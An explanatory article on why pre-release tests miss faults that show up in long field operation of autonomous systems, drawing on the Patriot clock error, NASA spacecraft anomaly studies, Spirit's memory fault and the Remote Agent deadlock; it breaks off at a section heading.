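# What long operating records of autonomous systems reveal that pre-release tests missed

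## How field records differ from pre-release tests, and why tests miss faults

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Examples include spacecraft, warehouse robots, driverless taxis, trading algorithms and LLM agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Engineers test these systems before release. Operators then run them, often for years, and the systems' logs regularly contain failures that testing did not reveal. Records of LLM agents cover only weeks or months, much less than those of spacecraft or industrial machines.

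Software engineers have long studied the gap between testing and operation. Most of the ideas needed to study it come from work on mainframes, aircraft and weapons done long before LLM agents existed.

### Terms

A *field record* is a log of what a system did and how it failed while doing its real job. It may consist of anomaly reports, incident reports, postmortems or production traffic. For a cash machine, it would be the bank's file of withdrawals that went wrong. A *pre-release test* is any trial run before a system goes into use and meant to predict how it will behave there, such as ten thousand scripted withdrawals in the manufacturer's laboratory. Simulations and benchmarks also count, as do backtests, which run a trading rule on past prices.

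A *fault* is a defect in the system, and a *failure* is the wrong behaviour that appears when something triggers the fault. For example, a programmer may leave no room for balances above 999,999. That fault may go unnoticed for years, until a customer with a larger balance tries to withdraw money and the withdrawal fails. Usage varies, however. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) uses "fault" only for a problem that an end user finds. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) uses "fault" for defects found in development and "failure" for those found in operation.

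*Exposure* is the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred, counted in runs, hours, miles or conversations. For cash machines, it might be 40 million withdrawals in a year. The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in use, and how often each occurs. For cash machines, that might be mostly small sums, a rush on Friday evenings and one foreign card in fifty. A reliability figure means little without both. *Software Reliability Theory* defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified time in a specified environment, so the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Because users select the code that runs and supply its input, as Derek Jones points out in The Shape of Code's *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (2026), a fault in a function that nobody uses causes no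 failures.

### Bohrbugs, Mandelbugs and the Patriot's clock

Engineers also sort faults by how predictably their failures recur. A *Bohrbug*, named after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom, causes the same failure whenever the same simple conditions recur. The cash machine fault involving millionaires is one example. A *Mandelbug*, named after the chaotic Mandelbrot set, causes failures that depend on timing, history or interactions, so they seem irregular and are hard to reproduce. The usual example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program change the same value and the result depends on which changes it first.

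Weiss and colleagues explain why such failures are so hard to trace. A coding mistake sets an internal variable to the wrong value, with no visible effect. Some steps later, the program uses that value to compute a second variable, then overwrites the first with a correct value. By the time an output goes wrong, the evidence of where the error began is gone. A tester who repeats the last few actions may well see the program work.

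Testing is effective against Bohrbugs, which are reproducible, and considerably less suitable for Mandelbugs, according to Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*. Even so, Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, put Mandelbugs at only about 20 to 40 per cent of the field faults in one commercial product, a range comparable to that in NASA's mission software. Most of the faults that testing missed were therefore probably Bohrbugs, which a tester would have found by trying the right input.

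An *aging-related bug* is a Mandelbug whose failures become more likely the longer the system runs, for example because memory fills up or rounding errors accumulate. The standard example is from the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the cause.

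The battery's computer stored the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it had to convert that count into a real number, which lost a little precision because its registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated the relative error at very nearly 2⁻²⁰, about one part in a million. The resulting timing error is trivial an hour after start-up, but it grows in proportion to the running time, and a Scud travels at about five times the speed of sound.

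| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place altogether. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers built it for Europe, to shoot down aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected crews to move it often and run it for only a few hours at one location. In the Gulf, crews generally kept batteries in fixed positions. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift in the radar's search area after eight hours of running. Army officials considered such long runs atypical, but they wrote a correction anyway and released it on 16 February. Five days later they warned users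 about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes every test. How often might it still fail? Let *p* be the chance of failure on a single run. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which such a spotless result would be a one-in-twenty event:

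(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has zero failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

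Ten thousand test runs without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that performs a million runs a day would fail 300 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test is too small to distinguish these cases. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same result by a different argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a program run for some period without failing should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first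 watch a billion such hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Other evidence, such as methods for gaining confidence from safe operation, can raise the odds, but in their analysis not nearly enough to make up for the missing hours.

All of this assumes that the system stays the same, the runs are independent, and the tester draws them from the operational profile. The last condition is easy to break without noticing. Suppose 2 per cent of real inputs are of a kind that the test set lacks, and the system fails on every one of them. Ten thousand clean test runs still yield a bound of 300 failures a day, but the system fails 20,000 times a day. Adding up hours can mislead in a similar way, because a thousand clean one-hour trials of a Patriot battery give no information about the hundredth hour of a continuous run.

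*Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes a method, developed at IBM, for testing software the way people will use it. Testers draw their cases from a written probability distribution of expected use. The resulting reliability estimate is only as good as that distribution, which someone has to write before the software has any users.

### Rare faults and old code

E. N. Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence on how rarely a fault can cause a failure, a 1984 analysis of the company's software products. Mills and colleagues report that, in his data, a single fault in a stable, released product caused a failure anywhere from once in 18 months to less than once in 5,000 years. More than half the faults caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Consistent with this, Littlewood and Strigini cite a finding that about a third of the faults in large systems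 produced errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Running time adds up across machines, so a fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation can appear much sooner when many machines are running. A laboratory that runs ten machines for a year has about a 0.2 per cent chance of encountering a given fault of this kind, while 5,000 customers will encounter it about once a year between them. If the product contains a thousand such faults, the laboratory can expect to see two of them in that year, and the customers will report about a thousand failures.

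These faults hardly matter to the average customer. Mills and colleagues calculated that one could remove more than 60 per cent of the errors and lower the failure rate by less than 3 per cent. But a misprinted line and a missed missile count equally in a failure rate, and where a single failure can kill, the rare faults deserve more attention than their frequency suggests. Jones (2020) calls the data set tiny in *What do we know about software reliability?*, though one of the few public ones to include usage, which IBM had because it charged customers by machine use. The exact intervals are for mainframe software from more than forty years ago.

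The wide spread of failure rates probably does carry over, because it explains why testers repeatedly see faults become harder to find as testing goes on. They find and fix the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves those that cause failures less often. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

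The number of faults found in testing is also a poor guide to how many remain. Fenton and Neil describe two releases of a large commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that then showed almost none in operation. They suggest that testers had worked hard on those modules and neglected the others, but they had no data on testing effort to confirm this.

To learn what sort of code escaped faults occur in, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, compared 7,128 defects that escaped testing with 7,128 that developers had caught before release. They chose both groups at random from the same open-source projects in C/C++ and Java. They searched project histories for changes that mentioned words such as "fix" or "bug" and recovered the faulty function from before each change. They used the linked issue reports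 to decide whether each defect had escaped testing. They took steps to reproduce the problem and details of the user's set-up as signs of an escaped defect, and a reference to a failed automated test as a sign of a caught one. They discarded cases with conflicting signs and found 12 errors when they checked 400 classifications by hand.

The code's history distinguished escaped defects from caught ones much better than its size or complexity did. The clearest difference was the age of the function containing the defect. For one escaped and one caught defect picked at random from the C/C++ projects, the probability that the escaped one is in the older function is about 63 percentage points higher than the probability that the caught one is. In Java the difference is about 39 points. Escaped defects also took longer to resolve, with a median of 25 days against 14 in C/C++ and 28 against 14 in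 Java.

Cotroneo and colleagues argue that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions about state and the order of events, and that a test of the current version does not recreate the conditions that break them. This is plausible, but the study did not measure use, so some of the age effect may come from old code having spent longer in users' hands. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, analysed problem reports from large projects and found that most of the errors that lasted until late in development or into operation were omitted logic, meaning that the code was simpler than the problem required. Tests can also miss these errors because a programmer who forgets a case in the code will probably forget it in the tests.

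### Four reasons a test misses a fault

The simplest reason tests miss faults is that testers stop too soon. The test conditions are right, and the fault would eventually appear if the tests kept running. Adams's 5,000-year faults are an example, and only the cost of longer testing prevents testers from finding them.

Tests miss other faults because the test conditions differ from those in use, and longer testing under the same conditions does not find them. This happened with the Patriot and with the European rocket Ariane 5, whose first flight failed on 4 June 1996 because its control software malfunctioned. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) recounts that engineers had reused a whole subsystem from Ariane 4. Ariane 4 was dependable, with 113 successful launches between 1988 and 2003, but that record was evidence about the software only on Ariane 4's flights and did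 not transfer to a different rocket.

Some conditions arise only because a system is deployed. Users gain skill and form habits, other machines react to the system, and opponents look for weaknesses. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* describes a failure in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, that occurred only when an operator entered a particular non-standard sequence of keystrokes fast enough. Operators needed practice to reach that speed, which they got by treating patients. This reason overlaps with a simple mismatch between test and field conditions, since a tester who knows about fast typing can write a script that types fast, but that knowledge came from deployment.

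Finally, there may be nobody measuring the behaviour. This leads to a *silent failure*, one that gives no usable signal to the people responsible. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes one in the Alto 2, an early personal computer with memory designed to correct its own errors. Because of a design error, neither the correction nor the simpler parity check worked in a quarter of that memory. The memory chips were good and most single-bit errors do not make software fail, so the machine seemed to work flawlessly, and its builders took two years to notice the fault. In an earlier machine, Maxc, the hardware reported the errors it corrected, but nobody had written software to read the reports.

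A single failure can have more than one of these causes. At Dhahran, the conditions differed from those the designers had planned for, and the American batteries were also running without data recorders.

### Biases of field records

A field record can expose what a test missed, but it is also a biased sample. Many failures never enter it, either because users had nothing to report, as with the Alto 2, or because they restarted the machine and carried on. Tracking systems also mix faults with other reports. In one study Jones cites, 43 per cent of the reported "faults" were requests for improvements. In another, people dealt with the really important faults on email lists, outside the tracker. Some reports describe intermittent problems that nobody can reproduce, a difficulty that affects Mandelbugs most.

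Field records also often omit how much a system was used. Without that figure, a list of incidents can't distinguish twelve failures in a thousand runs from twelve in ten million. Jones complains that most fault data lack any count of users or use: "the reported faults just magically appear." Newer data sets substitute downloads, installations or page views, which are weak proxies for running time. A drop in monthly reports from 40 to 10 could therefore mean either that engineers repaired the system or that fewer customers were using it.

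Operators also change systems while using them. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict. Every change produces a slightly different system with no operating history, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Strictly speaking, a year's log from a system updated monthly is twelve short records, and pooling them requires an argument that the updates did not matter. Even without updates, the early months may not predict the later ones well. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) followed a large operating system for two years after release and found that the mix of events triggering its faults changed.

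The people who run a system decide what to record. Portable data recorders for the Patriot existed in 1991, but GAO found that American commanders declined to use them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data revealed the drift. Companies also choose which incidents outsiders see, and usually hold the only full logs of their own systems. The number of published incidents therefore depends on candour as well as safety, and a company that publishes ten may well be running a safer system than one that publishes none.

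## Anomaly records from NASA spacecraft

NASA's robotic spacecraft are a good source of evidence on faults that testing missed. Engineers test them heavily because nobody can repair them after launch. The spacecraft fly for years, and their operators follow a standing procedure for reporting anything odd. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, keeps these reports in one database, and several groups of researchers have studied parts of it.

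### How an anomaly report works

JPL records spacecraft anomalies in an Incident/Surprise/Anomaly (ISA) report. The operator who noticed the problem describes it, an analyst investigates and adds the findings, and someone then records the corrective action. The report stays open until all three parts are complete and signed.

Operators write an ISA whenever the system behaves differently from what they expected. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) stress in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* that an ISA is not a defect report. The database therefore also includes near misses, in which a safeguard or a lucky change of mode prevented a serious failure, and cases where the spacecraft did what its designers intended but the operator had expected something else.

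In a typical case, an operator filed ISA report Z90507 on 14 March 2007 because the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter had switched to the second of its two redundant computers without being commanded to. Such events can interrupt the signal to Earth and sometimes threaten the mission, according to a lessons-learned notice from JPL. In October 2008, nineteen months later, the project applied a workaround recommended by the vendor that changed two settings in one of the computer's chips.

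Analysts sometimes enter the wrong cause for an anomaly. Nikora and Balcom, at JPL, investigated whether the lab's reports contain such errors, which would distort any count of "software" problems.

### Critical anomalies on seven spacecraft

Lutz and Mikulski collected the 199 critical anomaly reports (ISAs) on seven NASA spacecraft from each one's launch up to 21 August 2001. The projects had rated these reports critical, for example because the risk was unacceptable and had no workaround, or because the effect could be catastrophic. The spacecraft, launched between 1989 and 1999, were Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander, Stardust and Deep Space 1, which carried the Remote Agent planner.

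The seven spacecraft had spent a combined total of roughly 27 years in flight, based on their launch dates and allowing for the two lost at Mars in 1999. That is about seven critical reports per spacecraft per year, but the totals varied widely. Two spacecraft had eight reports each over the whole period, and another two had 59 and 61.

Two analysts classified every report separately and then settled their differences. They used a scheme from IBM that classifies each anomaly by what people were doing when it appeared, what condition triggered it, what they changed afterwards, and what kind of change it was. In 68 per cent of cases, the anomaly appeared during flight operations. Another 29 per cent appeared during system testing that took place during the mission, because teams keep writing and testing new software for a spacecraft long after launch.

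The most common trigger, at 35 per cent, was difficulty accessing or delivering data. Lutz and Mikulski had expected this to cause many minor annoyances but no critical anomalies. In 20 of the reports, engineers had trouble receiving data from the spacecraft and fixed it by changing software on the ground. A test bench that replaces the radio link with a cable would not show such problems. Another 20 anomalies came from poor control of files and versions during system tests, such as a missing file or the wrong build.

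An unusual situation triggered about a third of the anomalies. The spacecraft was recovering from an earlier fault, was carrying out a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument, or had a hardware failure. Sometimes two of these happened together, or one harmless event created the conditions for the next. Testers can rehearse each situation separately, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of situations. With 50 unusual situations, there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples.

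Only 36 anomalies, or 18 per cent, happened during critical phases of a mission, such as launch, entry into orbit or landing. A test campaign devoted to launches and landings would therefore leave out the conditions in which four-fifths of the critical anomalies arose. The rate of anomalies per hour may well have been higher in the critical phases, since many of them last only minutes or hours, but the study did not count the hours in each phase. Its definition also covered longer phases such as aerobraking, in which a spacecraft uses a planet's upper atmosphere to slow down.

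The most common correction was to a procedure or document, in 61 cases (31 per cent). Operators changed ground software in 45 cases and flight software in 44. Of the procedural fixes, 41 involved writing a new procedure or updating an old one. In 17 more, a suitable procedure existed but nobody had used it, usually because it had not reached the operators who needed it.

One reason to prefer a new procedure is that changing software in flight is dangerous. As *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) explains, operators have to send updates over intermittent, low-bandwidth radio links and fit them into a schedule that puts the mission's safety first. Defects present at launch can therefore last for years. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (2003), checked whether many procedural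 fixes were covering up flight software faults that people had avoided fixing. In this companion study of 189 critical reports from the same seven spacecraft, 145 reports led to no change in flight software, and only six of those involved a problem with it.

In 27 of the 199 cases, nobody fixed anything. In only five of these was the spacecraft lost before anyone could. Another eight were false alarms, in which the software behaved correctly but surprised its operator. False alarms still matter because an operator who misunderstands a healthy spacecraft may send it a harmful command.

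### Requirements that nobody had written

The companion study also sorted the 44 changes to flight software by what engineers had to do. Fifteen changed only code and nine changed the design. In eleven cases, engineers wrote a new requirement for something the software had not previously been asked to do. The rest were a mixture, including two repairs to faulty earlier patches.

None of the eleven corrected a wrong requirement. This differs from what testing had found on earlier spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Lutz's work from 1993, describes 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo that engineers caught before deployment. Most of the critical anomalies in that testing involved requirements or the interfaces between components. Lutz and Mikulski conclude that testing is good at removing mistaken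 requirements. Engineers are then left to discover the missing ones in flight.

Seven of the eleven new requirements dealt with rare events. On one spacecraft, both units in a redundant pair failed, the resulting messages overflowed a queue, and the computer restarted. On another, software requested data just as the data became unavailable, and several components lost synchronisation. Floating debris made it harder for a third spacecraft to determine its position. A designer could have anticipated any of these events, but would also have had to consider thousands of similar ones that never happened.

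The other four compensated for hardware problems. For instance, engineers added a capability after a damaged solar panel failed to deploy as planned, and wrote software to ignore electrical noise from a nearby antenna. Nobody can replace a broken part in deep space, so software takes over its work. In November 1999, Deep Space 1 lost the star tracker that told it which way it was pointing, and engineers reprogrammed its camera to do the job. After a few years in flight, a spacecraft may be running software written since launch on hardware that no longer works as it did when it was tested.

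Lutz and Mikulski were pessimistic about preventing such anomalies. They recommended more analysis of hazards and fault scenarios, but found it hard to see how the development process could readily change to anticipate these requirements. The Aerospace Corporation, which investigates anomalies on American national security satellites, instead blames most satellite failures on simple engineering errors, such as an overlooked requirement, a mix-up of units or a typo. Reviewers miss these errors because they can check flight hardware and software only against the requirements they know about. The two accounts disagree about how foreseeable the omissions were, but they may describe different kinds of events, since "anomaly" covers both a typo that loses a satellite and an odd coincidence that operators recover from. In both accounts, tests derived from a list of requirements cannot detect a failure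 to meet a requirement that is missing from the list.

### Most of the faults were repeatable

In *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010) used problems reported during operations to classify faults in the on-board software of 18 JPL and NASA missions. According to Weiss and colleagues, 61.4 per cent of the 520 faults were clearly Bohrbugs, the repeatable kind, and 36.5 per cent were Mandelbugs, the irregular kind. This is surprising because the faults that escape such thorough testing would be expected to be mostly Mandelbugs.

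Weiss and colleagues add, in brackets after the figure for Mandelbugs, that 4.4 per cent were aging-related. The wording leaves open whether this is a share of all the faults or only of the Mandelbugs, but arithmetic settles it. Mandelbugs made up 36.5 per cent of 520, which is 190 faults. Eight out of 190 is 4.2 per cent and nine is 4.7 per cent, so no whole number of faults gives 4.4. Out of all 520, however, 23 faults make exactly 4.4 per cent after rounding. The full breakdown is then:

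| Type of fault | Number | Share of all 520 |
|---|---|---|
| Bohrbugs | 319 | 61.4% |
| Mandelbugs, not aging-related | 167 | 32.1% |
| Aging-related bugs | 23 | 4.4% |
| Neither type established | 11 | 2.1% |

About one Mandelbug in eight was therefore aging-related.

Grottke and colleagues describe Bohrbugs as easy to isolate and remove during testing, yet more than 300 of them reached space. A Bohrbug is repeatable only in the sense that the failure returns when its conditions do, and those conditions can be simple but uncommon. In 2007, for example, the computers on a group of F-22 fighter aircraft crashed when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment. Presumably anyone who thought to fly a simulated aircraft across the line could have reproduced the failure at will.

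Bohrbugs, the repeatable faults, could make up most of the faults seen in flight even if testing removes a larger share of them than of Mandelbugs, because there may have been many more of them to begin with. Suppose a program starts with 1,600 Bohrbugs and 100 Mandelbugs, and testing removes 95 per cent of the Bohrbugs but only half of the Mandelbugs. Eighty Bohrbugs and 50 Mandelbugs remain, so 62 per cent of the remaining faults are Bohrbugs, almost exactly the proportion in the NASA data. The starting numbers are invented, since the study covers only faults that showed up in flight.

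The true share of Mandelbugs may be somewhat higher. Some reports of failures that nobody could reproduce may have been closed without an identified fault. The percentages also count faults rather than failures, so a Mandelbug that disrupted a mission ten times counts once. Neither point seems likely to overturn a majority this large.

Percentages also leave out when failures happen. Alonso, Grottke and colleagues (2012), in *The nature of the times to flight software failure during space missions*, studied the timing of failures in eight of the missions. They tested for trends separately in failures from Bohrbugs and failures from non-aging-related Mandelbugs. Lengthening gaps between failures mean that reliability is growing, as it should when engineers repair each fault or operators learn to avoid it, while shortening gaps mean that reliability is declining. Where they found no trend,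 they fitted probability distributions to the gaps, which a project can use to estimate the expected time to the next failure.

Bohrbugs may keep appearing late in a long spacecraft mission, rather than giving way to Mandelbugs, because new mission phases bring new software and conditions, and therefore untried inputs. In the commercial product Chillarege studied, the proportion of Mandelbugs even seemed to fall as the product aged, although he warned against generalising from one case.

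### Fifty-five accidents and close calls

In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and someone could, in hindsight, have written it differently. Thirty-one involved spacecraft, most of the others involved rockets or aircraft, and a few came from medicine and commerce. Nineteen ended with the loss of a vehicle or mission, and seven killed people.

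The software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents (85 per cent). In the other eight it crashed or stalled and produced none. Prokop calls this second kind "fail-silent", a standard engineering term that is easy to confuse with a silent failure, which goes unnoticed. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped sending output, but plausible wrong numbers may go unnoticed until the spacecraft hits the ground. Four of the eight cases without output were in ground systems, including a power grid and Facebook's network. The other four were among the 48 incidents involving spacecraft, rockets, aircraft and missiles.

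Prokop also judged that added code could have averted 22 of the incidents, or 40 per cent. One involved Mars Polar Lander, which shut down its landing engine too early after misreading a signal as a sign of touchdown. She classed nine of the 22, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as "unknown-unknowns", which no project could reasonably have foreseen. This implies that reasonable effort could have uncovered the need for the missing code in the other 13. She acknowledges that all these judgements are subjective, and hindsight makes missing code look more obvious than it was. Even so, they are consistent with the new requirements that Lutz and Mikulski found.

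Her percentages are not comparable with those from the JPL database, because the three sets of cases came about in different ways.

| Study | Source of the cases | What it took for a case to be included | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and Mikulski | Anomaly reports from seven spacecraft | Behaviour that surprised an operator and that the project rated critical | Triggers and corrections |
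| Grottke and colleagues | Problems reported on 18 missions | A fault in the on-board software | Types of fault |
| Prokop | Publications, archives and accident reports, 1962–2023 | Loss, delay or a serious close call, with credible documents | Forms and origins of bad behaviour |

Two NASA teams spent two years searching for Prokop's incidents and took all they could document, but the record they searched favours spectacular failures. Software that steers a rocket off course leads to an inquiry and a public report, while a computer that restarts and carries on may lead only to an ISA. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of wrong output among failures serious enough to become known, and the share among all failures could be quite different. JPL's database avoids much of this bias, but outsiders rarely get to see such data. *example of an initial analysis of some new nasa data* (2025) describes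 a set of 1,934 NASA fault reports as very rare, and those came from the development and testing of one mission's software before it flew. A broader preliminary study, *Toward Baselining Software Anomalies in NASA Missions* (Layman, Zelkowitz and colleagues, 2012), analysed 14,500 anomalies from unmanned missions to establish how many involved software and how risky these were. The 199 critical reports and 55 accidents are small and unusual samples by comparison.

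The selection of incidents matters most for Prokop's finding on restarts. She judged that rebooting the computer would have cleared the problem in only four of the 55 incidents. Trivedi, Grottke and Lopez (2024) are much more optimistic. In *Rethinking Software Fault Tolerance*, they argue that running the program in a new or modified environment can often deal with failures caused by Mandelbugs. A restart is the simplest way to do this.

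Both can be right. A restart helps when the failure depended on a temporary state of the machine, as it does with many Mandelbugs. It does not fix missing code or a wrong number in a data file, which are common among Prokop's incidents, and a rocket in flight has no time for one. When a restart does work, the event is less likely to become an accident and so less likely to enter her list. Her figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often restarts work in everyday operation, though it is a good reason not to rely on a restart as the only safeguard.

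### Spirit's flash memory

The rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on January 21, its 18th Martian day on the surface. Prokop lists the cause as repeated computer resets due to saturated memory.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. To find these files, the computer also kept a copy of their directory in its working memory, which is much faster but limited in size. Files had accumulated during the seven-month flight to Mars and the first weeks of work there. Deleting old files did not free the space their entries took up in the directory, so the directory kept growing.

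Eventually the copy needed more working memory than was available. A program stopped because it could not get the extra memory it needed, and the computer reset itself. A reset normally gives the software a clean start by emptying working memory, but Spirit's computer read the directory from flash memory again on starting up, ran out of room and reset again. During this time, the rover also failed to shut down for the night, which drained its batteries.

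Controllers broke the loop by commanding the computer to start without using the flash memory. With the rover stable, they could find the cause and delete files, and they later reformatted the flash memory. Spirit returned to normal work in early February and operated for years afterward.

Spirit's failure was an aging-related bug that a restart could not cure, because the accumulation was in storage that keeps its contents through a restart. Operators had to clean the storage itself. A restart can cure other aging-related bugs, such as the Patriot's clock error, the only one of Prokop's 47 wrong-output incidents that she thinks a reboot would have cleared.

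Prokop traces the fault to data (configuration or stored parameters) rather than missing code. She does not class it as an unknown-unknown, so in her judgement the project could reasonably have found it. Trivedi (2021), in *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems*, notes that aging failures are very difficult to observe in experiments because they take so long to build up. With Spirit, hours of running mattered less than the number of files the computer had created since anyone last cleared the flash memory. Any number of short tests would have missed the fault if each began with freshly formatted memory. An afternoon's test might have revealed it if it had started with a directory as large as Spirit's was by its 18th day on Mars.

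## The Remote Agent planner: thousands of ground runs and a deadlock in flight

NASA built Deep Space 1, one of the seven spacecraft in Lutz and Mikulski's study, to try out new technology. In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of it, becoming the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft. Within a day the program stalled because of a fault that had caused no failure in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

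### How Remote Agent worked

Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with exact times. With Remote Agent, they sent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes its three main parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule of activities, using a model of the spacecraft that included rules such as "the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it". The executive broke each activity into commands and ran several activities at once. Livingstone, a diagnosis program, compared the commands with sensor readings to work out which component had failed, and recommended a repair. If the repair did not work, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

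### How the team tested it

The team had six kinds of testbed, from ordinary workstations to benches with a flight computer and spare flight hardware. The workstations ran up to 35 times as fast as the flight computer, and their simulators could skip idle time, so a six-day scenario took less than an hour. The best benches ran in real time, and other teams needed them too. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of these benches.

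The engineers ran most tests on the simplest testbeds. They expected the results to carry over because Remote Agent exchanged messages with the rest of the spacecraft's software through the same interfaces on every testbed. They tried the most likely faults on a medium-fidelity testbed and kept the best testbeds for the scenario they expected to fly and a few safety checks.

The planner worried the spacecraft's operators most. It had billions of possible inputs, but *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports that the testers could run fewer than 300 cases on each release. They described each planning problem by 20 parameters and chose cases so that every pair of selected values occurred together at least once. These cases missed a fault that depended on three values at once: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next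 navigation photographs and the length of a turn. The tests also assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour.

Two months before the flight, the project imposed new restrictions, and the team had to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had no slack between activities, and the planner began to run out of time before finding a plan. The team wrote 88 new cases around the moments when the structure of the plan would change, and found two more bugs. The planner showed no faults in flight.

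The formal tests focused on the spacecraft models and exercised the programs that used them, including the executive, only as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues considered this reasonable for code that had run unchanged for years, but some of the executive's code was newer.

### The flight

The team had planned to start with a 12-hour trial that used neither onboard planning nor the ion engine. Another problem on the spacecraft used up much of the available time, and the project went straight to the two-day scenario. The shorter trial would have exercised the executive, but nobody knows whether it would have exposed the fault.

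Remote Agent took over at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. While searching for its first plan, the planner followed a different path than it had in a ground run the day before. This worried the team, who later found that the spacecraft and the testbed had different versions of a file listing target asteroids. The plan was correct. Over the next hours Remote Agent photographed asteroids, made a new plan after a simulated camera fault and started the ion engine.

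Around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to shut down the engine. Plan execution had stopped, but the rest of the software was running normally and the spacecraft was in no danger. Engineers used low-level commands to collect information from the executive, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives met. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

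Two tasks in the executive depended on signals from each other. Before sleeping, one task compared the current signal count with the count it had last recorded, so that it would not miss a signal that came while it was busy. But the check and the sleep were separate steps, and the scheduler, which decides which task runs next, could switch tasks between the two steps.

| Step | First task | Second task |
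|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the count and finds no new signal | Ready to run |
| 2 | Paused by the scheduler before it can sleep | Sends a signal, then waits for one in return |
| 3 | Resumes and goes to sleep, waiting for a signal that has already come | Still waiting |

Each task was now waiting for the other, a condition called deadlock. Putting the check and the sleep inside a critical section, code that the scheduler may not interrupt, fixes the fault. The fault was a Mandelbug because it caused a failure only when the scheduler switched tasks between the check and the sleep.

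The engineers wrote a patch and, overnight, a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The project accepted the scenario but flew it with the unpatched software. Managers thought that the patch hadn't been tested enough and that a second deadlock within six hours was very unlikely. The team prepared a procedure in case it happened.

The deadlock did not recur on Friday, 21 May, but a message about the ion engine was lost between the spacecraft's main software and Remote Agent, which left Remote Agent with a wrong record of the engine's state. The error was harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. The engineers had known that a lost message could have this effect, but had left out the periodic updates that would have corrected the record because they considered them beyond the scope of an experiment. When Bernard and colleagues reported on the flight nine months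 later, they still did not know why the message had been lost.

### What the 3,000 runs covered

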